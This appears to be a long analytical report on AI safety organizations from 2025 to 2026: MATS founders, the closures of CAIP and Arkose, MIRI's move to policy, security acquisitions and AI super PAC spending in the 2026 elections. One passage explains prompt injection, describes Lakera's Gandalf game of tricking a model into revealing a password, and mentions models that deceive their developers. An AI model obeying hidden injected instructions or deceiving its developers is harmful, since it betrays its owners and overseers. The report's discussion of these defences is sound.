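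A late-2025 survey of MATS alumni doesn't establish where they go to work. Only 123 people responded, just over a quarter of those MATS had trained, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. The employer categories must also overlap, which makes the results hard to interpret. In one recent cohort, 94% of respondents were counted as working at a safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company.

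Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their skills, and almost as often with strengthening their CVs. In its written summary, MATS says connections and CVs mattered most, which doesn't match its table.

### From fellows to founders

MATS says that 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety startups. It uses "startup" loosely, since the examples in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* include Timaeus, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which was a nonprofit until 2026. Kidd describes the same 10% even more broadly, as having founded "orgs or teams."

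MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it recruited for summer 2026. It was then running two programmes a year of about 100 people each, so around 250 of those fellows had probably finished before 2025. The ten percent of that group who became founders would number about 25. The number of organizations must be lower, because some founders started one together.

McAleese found 22 technical organizations founded in 2023 and 2024 that were still active in 2025, with 165 staff in total. Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex are among them and had about 29 of those staff. MATS also claims Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs, which are not among the 22. They may have been founded in other years, or McAleese may have missed them.

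Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says the organization "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, several alumni also mentioned starting research organizations. Hobbhahn is well placed to judge his own case, but ambitious people are more likely both to get into MATS and to start organizations, so the programme can't be credited with all 25.

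Other programmes aim to create organizations directly. Catalyze, which helps founders meet and get started, announced the results of one winter programme in *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*. Eleven is nearly as many as the 13 independent technical organizations McAleese counted for all of 2024, but some were at a very early stage. For example, the two co-founders of Wiser Human, in London, expected it to be a nonprofit but were still considering a company.

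In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to start organizations. Kidd had argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers and prolific writers too much status, which drives away people who could build organizations for others to work in. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he helps run one such organization.

One commenter replied that founding a safety organization is very hard and generally recommended it only after some experience in the field. A founder has to keep deciding which research is worth doing, with no mentor to ask and little feedback when the answer is wrong. Another commenter said that safety nonprofits get feedback mostly from funders, AI companies and peers, rather than from customers as a normal startup does.

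Someone then asked whether anyone at Apollo had been highly experienced when it started. Apollo is a good counterexample, but it is also the success MATS mentions most often. The 10% figure includes only active startups, and MATS doesn't say how many of its alumni started something that failed. Without that number, it's hard to say whether encouraging inexperienced founders is a good bet.

### Does anyone train advocates?

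When the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, a former staff member complained that more than ten programmes trained AI safety researchers but none trained advocates. Most advocates for AI safety had over ten years' experience, and beginners had few ways to enter the field.

The claim was probably close to true at the time. Horizon and Talos train people for policy jobs, but Horizon takes no policy positions. The former staff member named Talos as a model for an advocacy programme.

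By 2026, some programmes prepared people for work other than traditional research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is for projects of this kind, and GovAI welcomes people with experience in communications or issue advocacy. Successif, which helps professionals move into AI safety work, offers a free 17-week course. According to *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, participants learn to turn research into policy "through legislation, regulation, or advocacy."

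The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group in Washington, pays its fellows $5,000 for about five hours' work a week from September 2026 to February 2027. The fellow with the best policy memo and advocacy plan can win another $1,000. The projects described in its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) include improving how the government evaluates AI models it might use.

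These programmes are still small or part-time. MATS made about 120 offers for a single summer. Horizon pays newcomers' salaries for a year while they learn the job in congressional offices, but no programme seems to do the same for advocacy groups.

US tax rules make lobbying harder to fund than research. Advocacy groups with money can hire people who already know Congress, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did.

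Horizon may be training some future advocates. A fellow who spends two years in a Senate office learns how a bill gets written and whom to call about it, which is much of what a lobbying group needs to know. Horizon's published figures combine all policy jobs, so it isn't clear how many of its alumni have gone on to lobby.

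## Closures, mergers and changes of purpose

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in June 2023 to press Congress for strong AI safety laws and closed about two years later because it ran out of money. It is the best-documented failure among the new policy organizations. Its director and a former staff member both wrote about it at length, and both blamed donors more than people who know those donors do.

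Arkose, which recruited experienced researchers, closed for lack of money. An Oxford institute closed even though donors were willing to fund it. Large security companies bought several startups. MIRI, the oldest technical safety organization, shifted its focus to policy.

### What the Center for AI Policy did

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). It hired its first professionals that winter, and many of the volunteers left soon afterwards. Thomas Larsen was chief executive when CAIP introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its first funding had come from private donors and the Lightspeed Grants programme, and it was already asking for more.

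CAIP wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI," meaning the knowledge, staff and legal power to shut down the most advanced AI projects in an emergency. It told officials that it was worried about human extinction, while most other groups in Washington used milder language.

Jason Green-Lowe joined the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) to write legislation and later became its executive director. CAIP published his model bill in April 2024 and, a year later, a version meant to appeal more to Republicans. The newer bill would make developers of the most advanced AI hire private auditors before releasing a model. A small government office would check the audits and could block the release. Companies that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, so that officials knew who was collecting the chips.

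The bill did not include a ban or a pause. Green-Lowe had found that congressional staffers invited him back when he proposed mandatory audits, but gave him blank stares and soon ended the meeting when he raised the idea of banning research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

By May 2025 CAIP had held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional staff. At one event that February, 14 university teams demonstrated dangers of AI to staffers on Capitol Hill, and Congressman Bill Foster came for half an hour.

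Green-Lowe also wrote that his team met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with 406 meetings, or a little over 50 a quarter. Congress has 535 members, so meeting half of their offices every quarter would have taken about five times as many meetings. CAIP probably met people more often once it had more staff, but it is unlikely to have reached that pace.

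Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe left the offices unnamed, saying that naming them would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

Some of CAIP's other work is easier to check. Surprisingly, it was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to verify who their customers are. The bill was cheap and fairly uncontroversial, and it addressed one of the field's main fears, that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon and order the parts by mail.

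### How it ran out of money

CAIP reached its full size of ten people in January 2025. At that size, it needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $160,000 per person including overheads. It had averaged about six full-time staff over its two years, so it probably spent a little under $2 million in total. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent $2.6 million in 2024 alone.

Fundraising had been easy in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he spent about 80 hours finding a new employee and about one hour raising the money for that employee's first year of salary.

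In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and four other possible donors turned it down or didn't reply. Those who gave a reason said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, or that others had told them CAIP was a poor use of money.

In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Green-Lowe appealed for funding on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one reader gave $10,000.

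Green-Lowe denied that bad planning had caused the crisis, arguing that a team of ten had looked modest given the money available in 2024. But CAIP had no guaranteed income, and four months after it reached full size, it had only enough money for one month. A more cautious director would have waited for some of the next year's money before hiring so many people.

He also argued that he couldn't cut staff in May. CAIP had two lobbyists for all of Congress, and they needed support from policy experts and organizers because congressional staffers kept asking whom CAIP represented. Even if that's wrong, halving the team so late would have kept CAIP open for only another month or so.

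### The dispute over why donors left

According to the former staff member, CAIP's biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some employees were in jobs that didn't suit them, and the team lacked technical expertise. A reorganization only partly fixed these problems. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

Larsen, one of the early departures, left in spring 2024, less than a year after CAIP opened. The director later explained that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, and doubted that CAIP could achieve much in the short time he thought was left before superintelligence. He also preferred research, writing and forecasting, and went on to co-write *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo.

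A chief executive who gives up on his own organization's plan is a bad sign for donors, but the director thought they had given this far too much weight. The timing does not show whether Larsen's departure put donors off. They were still generous in 2024, after he had left, but many grants last about a year, so some donors may not have had to decide again until 2025.

The former staff member also blamed donors for setting too high a bar for advocacy, which by one rough estimate gets less than 3% of AI safety spending. Donors worried that a weak group would use up time that legislators could have given to a better one. The former staff member doubted this, arguing that a good meeting makes a politician more interested in the next one. Foster, for example, went to other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstration.

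But CAIP's director had estimated that an average staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that's right, one half-hour meeting with CAIP could take up all of that time, so donors had good reason to care who got it.

Donors also feared that advocacy could backfire, for instance by making AI safety one party's cause, whereas a failed research paper usually just wastes money. CAIP tried to reduce this risk by building relationships with both parties, and the former staff member pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. Nobody the former staff member consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

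In a later essay, the director criticized how donors make decisions. He had spent five years helping to run public grants for homelessness services, which scored every application against written criteria. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, and anyone could look up the scores. He found nothing similar among the main AI safety funders, and never learned how many meetings or changes to bills they had expected from CAIP.

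One major donor did describe a method of estimating how much good a law would do if it passed and then asking how close it had come to passing. The director replied that CAIP's proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. Whether that makes them a better bet depends on how unlikely they were. With a written list of criteria, he could have seen how CAIP measured up, but the list wouldn't have settled whether the bill's chance of passing was one in 50 or one in 5,000.

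Some readers of the appeal suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies didn't want to fund anyone who might slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and still funded CAIP. MIRI's refusal is also hard to explain this way, because MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

A reader who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors, such as Politico's 2023 article on fellows in Congress, had made donors nervous. That coverage may have scared some donors, but Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million afterward, so it was still willing to pay for lobbying in Washington.

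Several people familiar with the donors told the former staff member that the main problem was CAIP's own shortcomings, more than any general dislike of advocacy. The former staff member found this fairly convincing and began to give CAIP's mistakes more weight.

Another reader, who did not claim to know what CAIP had done wrong, argued that funders often hear things in private that they can't publish. When all of them reject a well-known organization, the reader wrote, a small donor should suspect a good reason and be slow to step in. The director replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' decision if someone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic, but nobody had.

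The comparison with ARI supports the account given by people who know the donors. Both groups lobbied Congress on AI from 2023, but ARI got the money. ARI was led by a former congressman, while CAIP began with volunteers who were new to politics. By 2025 CAIP had three people who each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill, but its reputation had already suffered.

ARI also asked Congress for less than CAIP did. CAIP concentrated on binding rules and left modest measures, such as more money for voluntary standards, to ARI. Donors may therefore have preferred ARI's team, its goals, or both. Most likely, CAIP lost its donors' confidence through its early mistakes and could not replace those donors because too few others were willing to fund blunt lobbying.

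### Arkose and AI Safety Support

Groups that helped people into technical research had similar trouble. Arkose was a nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in AI safety. Most training programmes wait for applications, but Arkose often emailed researchers who had published at the three leading machine learning conferences to offer them a call. It spoke to 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and 179 of the calls came from these emails.

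Arkose reported that 78% of the professionals who answered said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% answered, so those who said yes were about 41% of everyone Arkose called. They also answered right after the call, before they had time to act on it. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or later publications, which would have been much better evidence.

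Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and got little or no feedback. It could have changed its plans to suit them, but it had little money left and didn't know what they wanted, so it closed in 2025. It guessed that funders might have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. If so, they had the same fear of doing harm that made them cautious about advocacy.

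AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, stopped most of its own work in 2023. It had published a newsletter, offered free health coaching to people in the field and handled money and paperwork for small projects. Its leader called this an indefinite pause and cited burnout and lack of funds. He did not want new donations, because he no longer wanted to run the charity.

The charity had run out of money while it waited for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was short of money itself. A private donor who could have funded the charity for a whole year hesitated, assuming that the fund had not decided because it knew of some problem. But the fund would already have rejected an application that fell below its usual standard.

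Small donors wrongly treated a larger funder's silence as a bad sign, and the charity lost its best chance of another year as a result. Small donors often read silence this way, which may well be sensible on average. Outsiders can't tell whether something similar happened to Arkose. It is a less likely explanation for CAIP, since at least some donors there explicitly refused.

A short reply would have helped in all three cases. The head of AI Safety Support mainly asked for better communication, which he thought would be easier to achieve than faster decisions. If the fund had told him it was short of money, he could have told the private donor.

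### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and its researchers did much of the early thinking about the dangers of advanced AI. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles in the university's philosophy faculty. From 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

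This account comes from the institute, but the institute had willing donors, including Open Philanthropy, so lack of interest in its work can't be the main explanation for its closure. A university can close a centre that outside donors are willing to fund, because the centre needs the university's permission to employ anyone.

GovAI began inside the institute but avoided this problem by becoming an independent nonprofit in 2021, after the hiring freeze had started. Much of Oxford's work on AI governance therefore continued elsewhere. An independent nonprofit has to find its own accountants and office, but a university faculty can't stop it from hiring.

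### MIRI moves to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had changed direction several times before. It started in 2000, under another name, with the aim of speeding up the creation of advanced AI, but turned to AI's risks within a few years. In 2013 it moved from public outreach to mathematics, mainly the theory of how an ideal reasoning system would make decisions. In 2018 it changed its research plans again and began keeping most of its results private.

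In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment before someone built superintelligence. They thought the best remaining hope was for governments to agree to halt its development, and that MIRI should help persuade them. The team working on MIRI's older mathematical research left later that year.

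The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest technical AI safety organization, moved from research to policy. It brought an established name, its own donors and two well-known writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Most new advocacy groups would struggle to get as much attention as the book did.

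MIRI still employs researchers, but they now study questions such as how countries could check that others were complying with an agreement to stop developing advanced AI. This work requires technical knowledge, though it is written mostly for officials.

Larsen and MIRI both expected superintelligence soon, but drew nearly opposite conclusions about what to work on. Larsen left CAIP because he thought there was too little time for slow political work, while MIRI moved from research to politics because it thought research would take too long and politics was more likely to help.

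### Mergers and purchases

Mergers between nonprofits are hard to find in this field. The Campaign for AI Safety started in 2023 and wanted a moratorium on large-scale work to make AI more capable. It ran a competition for students to draft a treaty imposing one. It later reportedly joined the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, but this is unconfirmed.

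Purchases of startups are better documented. In 2024 the network equipment maker Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, whose software automatically searched AI models for weaknesses and blocked dangerous inputs. In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, whose products included a scanner for malicious code in AI models. Another security company, Check Point, bought Lakera the same year.

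Lakera, a Zurich company, protects AI systems against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a model do something its owner doesn't want. It became known for Gandalf, a popular online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Lakera learned many of the tricks people try from the game.

The buyers wanted to add protection for AI to the security products they already sold. That should bring the startups' tools to far more businesses than a startup could reach alone. But all three startups worked mainly on attacks by outsiders, and a security company has little reason to have them work on dangers its customers don't ask about, like a model that deceives its own developers.

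### Why startups find buyers and nonprofits usually don't

Protect AI was doing well when Palo Alto Networks bought it for $634.5 million, almost six times the $108.5 million it had raised. None of the three sales shows what happens to a safety startup that fails.

A failing startup is more likely to be sold than a failing nonprofit. Its owners, the shareholders, can sell their shares or let the company sell its software and customer contracts. A larger company may pay just to get a team of engineers that already works well together. Investors have a reason to look for a buyer even if they might recover only a small part of their money.

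A nonprofit has no shares, so nobody earns a return by finding a buyer. It can sell its assets, as Apollo Research's nonprofit sold its intellectual property to the new Apollo company, but it has to use the money for its own purposes.

CAIP also had little that another organization needed to buy. Its most valuable asset was its staff's relationships with congressional offices, and anyone who wanted those could hire the lobbyists. Taking over all of CAIP would have required raising another $1.6 million a year, largely from the donors who had just refused to give it. A merger would have saved a little on administration, but salaries and health insurance made up more than 90% of CAIP's costs.

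Nonprofits that close tend to give away whatever might still be useful. A former CAIP staff member compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor, and Arkose offered advice to people planning similar outreach. This helps new founders but doesn't keep an experienced team together.

Here are the main confirmed endings from 2024 onwards. The table leaves out funders and government bodies.

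| Organization | Founded | Side | Ending | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Technical, now policy | Changed purpose, 2024 | Alignment research unlikely to succeed in time |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Technical | Closed, 2024 | Oxford faculty stopped hiring and fundraising, then let contracts end |
| Robust Intelligence | 2019 | Technical (startup) | Bought by Cisco, 2024 | Buyer wanted AI protection for its products |
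| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | Policy | Closed, 2025 | Lack of funding |
| Arkose | By 2023 | Technical | Closed, 2025 | Lack of funding |
| Protect AI | 2022 | Technical (startup) | Bought by Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | Buyer wanted AI protection for its products |
| Lakera | 2021 | Technical (startup) | Bought by Check Point, 2025 | Buyer wanted AI protection for its products |

CAIP and Arkose were the only new nonprofits that closed, and both cited a lack of funding. That explains little without knowing why donors stopped giving, since almost every nonprofit has run out of money by the time it closes. CAIP's case is unusual only because so many people tried to explain publicly why its donors stopped.

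### Endings in 2026

The clearest ending of 2026 was the closure of a funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which the fund reported in *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds started a successor with about $1 million. Apollo Research and Luthien became companies that year but kept their main work, so they don't count as endings.

In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission friendlier to industry. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the center's director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026, so it again had no permanent head. Nonprofits that work with the center would have to rebuild those relationships under the next director.

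More groups than this have probably closed in 2026. US nonprofits publish their tax filings long after the year they cover, so a group that stopped work in the spring could still look healthy in its latest public filing. Websites can also stay online for years after the last employee has left.

### Why lists miss most endings

The LessWrong history of the field lists eight closures or changes of purpose since 2024, compared with 31 new organizations. By that count, the field looks very safe for new organizations.

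Only two of the eight are closures, those of the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 after the team's two leaders left. Because the team was part of a company, the history records the closure of only one independent organization in two and a half years.

The other six are changes of purpose. They include MIRI's turn to policy, but two were at Open Philanthropy, which is a funder. The history counts each change separately.

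The list of closures omits CAIP and Arkose, although both announced their endings on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the author had found the new organizations. It will therefore also miss groups that stop without telling anyone.

AI Safety Support had been inactive for a while when its leader announced that it was pausing. He posted only a short note because he expected that he would never write a full explanation if he waited until he had time for one. The charity still exists and supports other projects, so an official register would not show that anything had ended.

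Closures are easiest to miss among the smallest groups, and many of the new technical organizations are tiny. If one member of a two-person group joins an AI company and the other returns to university, the group may close without a board meeting or an announcement, and nobody may be left to update its website.

Founders also have little to gain from describing a failure, especially if they will soon ask the same few donors to support something else. CAIP's director still described his group's failure in seven essays, and much of what outsiders know about how these donors treat advocacy groups comes from him. Donors have published much less about why they turned CAIP down.

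## Policy and campaign groups founded in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, a few months after the Center for AI Policy ran out of money, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign organization that favors light regulation of AI. They promised it more than $100 million, about 60 times the annual cost of running the Center for AI Policy.

The policy organizations founded in 2023 mostly used research, polls or lobbying to persuade public officials. Several of those founded in 2025 and 2026 spend money to influence elections. More of the newer groups than of the 2023 ones work on state laws, and some grew out of conservative politics and child safety campaigns. The newer groups' donors include venture capitalists, AI executives and Anthropic, while many of the 2023 groups depended on funders close to effective altruism.

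These are the main new groups, all of them American, and one coalition.

| Group | Launched | Kind | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | Super PAC network | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Late 2025 | Nonprofit with super PACs | Stricter rules for AI developers |
| Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | Advocacy group | Public attention to the dangers of advanced AI |
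| Secure AI Project | 2025 | Advocacy group | State safety laws for AI developers |
| Alliance for a Better Future | March 2026 | Advocacy group | Safeguards for children, families and workers |
| Guardrails Alliance | June 2026 | Super PAC | To defeat candidates the AI industry supports |
| Tomorrow Together | 2026 | Super PAC | Stricter rules |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | September 2026 | Coalition of over 50 organizations | AI that serves people |

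New labour groups are harder to find. Unions already had lobbyists and campaign funds, so they could take up AI without founding anything.

### What a super PAC can do

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies have put much more money into elections through super PACs and through nonprofits that keep their donors secret, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

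Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) nonprofits, which US law bars from supporting or opposing candidates. They can criticize a bill, but a super PAC can spend millions of dollars on ads against the legislator who wrote it. Other legislators then have a reason to avoid the subject, whatever they think of the bill.

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, attacking critics and rewarding allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake took credit, as White recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

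Super PACs have to name their donors in public filings. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit usually doesn't, so campaign networks tend to have both.

### Leading the Future and the case against state laws

Leading the Future's main super PAC passes most of the money it raises to two others: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run ads about AI policy without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. In 2026 a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, began supporting candidates who favour data centres.

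*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) quotes the launch press release, which described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators." However, three households supplied nearly all of the money the main super PAC had raised by mid-October 2026, which was about $76 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million together. Other backers included the venture capitalist Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

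Leading the Future wants Congress to write one set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Developers usually release the same model nationwide, so the group argues that with 50 states making rules, they must either follow all of them or build for the strictest, which lets one state in effect set policy for the rest. Large companies can afford the lawyers this takes, but startups may not be able to. The group also argues that any delay gives Chinese developers time to catch up.

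In September 2026, Zac Moffatt, the network's other leader, said the United States could keep its lead by "embracing innovation and advancing responsible policies," according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. So the network says it accepts some regulation, as long as it is federal.

The worry about startups is reasonable for broad laws that cover any business using AI. It applies much less to the two best-known state laws on advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The worry about conflicting rules is harder to dismiss, because two states could require different tests of the same model, and compliance costs would grow as more states added their own requirements.

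Leading the Future's plan also has a political weakness. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the 2026 elections that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," and a law overriding the states would normally need those votes too. Spending money is an effective way to stop bills in Congress, but state laws stay in force if Congress passes nothing.

### Public First and the case for stricter rules

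Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, started Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Much like its rival, it combines a nonprofit, Public First Action, with one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and another for Republicans, Defending Our Values.

Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by July 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated its money could not go towards elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network. Anthropic's condition probably makes less difference than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and policy work, the group can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

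Public First wants developers to be more open about their models, someone to monitor the risks, and states to remain free to set their own safeguards. The best answer from its side to the complaint that states could create 50 sets of rules is that Congress has not passed national rules to replace them. Overriding state laws now would leave developers with hardly any binding safety rules.

This objection is strong against overriding state laws first and writing national rules later, but much weaker against a single bill that does both. A safety group could support such a bill if its national rules were strict enough.

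Shaunna Thomas launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to counter industry groups like Leading the Future. Tomorrow Together, another new super PAC on the same side, announced $4 million in spending in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Some critics see little difference between the two big networks. Campaign Legal Center groups OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big AI." It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-linked super PACs and secretive nonprofits before the 2026 elections, and argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters whichever policy the donors prefer. The networks disagree about important laws, but both depend on people who expect to make money from AI, and neither wants to stop its development.

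### How much they raised and spent

Reports about these groups often mix up three kinds of figures: what donors promised, what they paid, and what the groups spent on elections.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Groups that want stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Over $100 million at launch, later $140 million | No figure found |
| Raised | $76 million by 14 October 2026 (main super PAC) | $80 million (Public First Action's own claim) |
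| Spent on federal candidates by 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (Public First's own figure) |

Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million for that year. The larger figure could include pledges or undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit arm, so the filing is a much safer guide to how much money the group could use.

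Transfers between committees make it easy to count the same money twice. By mid-October, the main super PAC had paid out $52 million, but it had transferred $47 million of this to other committees and bought no election ads itself. Counting both the $47 million and what Think Big and American Mission then spent would roughly double the apparent size of the campaign.

The spending figures to 20 October are CNBC's, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the later totals, which are higher partly because they include the last two weeks of the campaign, and probably also because they include state races and issue ads.

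Counts differ on which side spent more, depending on which committees they include. In CNBC's figures, the groups that want stricter rules spent slightly more. PaidForPolitics counted $25.6 million for them and $36 million for groups that want looser rules, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections*. By either count, the industry's opponents were no longer far outspent, as they had been in lobbying.

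All AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker White runs. That is about 2.5% of the $3.1 billion that outside groups had spent on congressional races by late October. Elon Musk alone gave about $446 million. The AI networks were among the largest single-issue groups but small compared with the parties' own super PACs.

Even the filings don't show where all the money ended up. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Sledge's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Such payments can hide who was ultimately paid to make or run an ad. A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks election disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

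### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target the previous November.

Bores was far from leading a crowded field at the time, and the attack helped his campaign, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Being the first target of a $100 million fund gave him publicity he could not have bought and won him support from people who worry about AI.

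Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups that favour AI safety brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. The day before the vote, Piper had called Leading the Future a spectacular failure. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, accused Carson and his allies of trying to explain away an embarrassing defeat. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, republished the news report that included his accusation.

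But it is hard to call the result a win for light regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either company. Leading the Future may have kept one author of a state AI law out of Congress while making AI regulation a much bigger subject in the campaign, as Bores argued afterwards.

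The spending shows that a legislator who writes an AI law can attract $8 million in attacks but also twice as much in support, so the attacks might not deter a colleague from writing a similar bill.

The race damaged Leading the Future's relations with its donors. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he backed out of giving another $25 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September. In October, Conway let it be known that he regretted his donation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

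### The November elections

According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and opposition to AI data centres helped shape several important races. Both networks claimed success.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Leading the Future won a larger share mainly because it picked easier races. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

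Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

Leading the Future usually lost when it took risks in November. Its biggest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whom American Mission and Building the Future backed with $4.8 million. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

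These defeats don't prove that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money. Republicans did very badly that night, and most of those in the closest races lost whichever network had backed them. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican super PAC had spent almost $1.6 million in the primary to help Scott Singer. Leading the Future had spent about $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who kept his seat. The side that spent more AI money lost, but it had also backed the Republican.

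The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a congressman from California, is somewhat better evidence that campaign spending can affect a result. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both candidates are Democrats, so the national swing between the parties can't explain the result. But this is only one race, and she may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

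Public First had its clearest successes with legislators who already had a record on AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. Whether or not Public First's money decided their races, both know from experience how companies fight AI bills.

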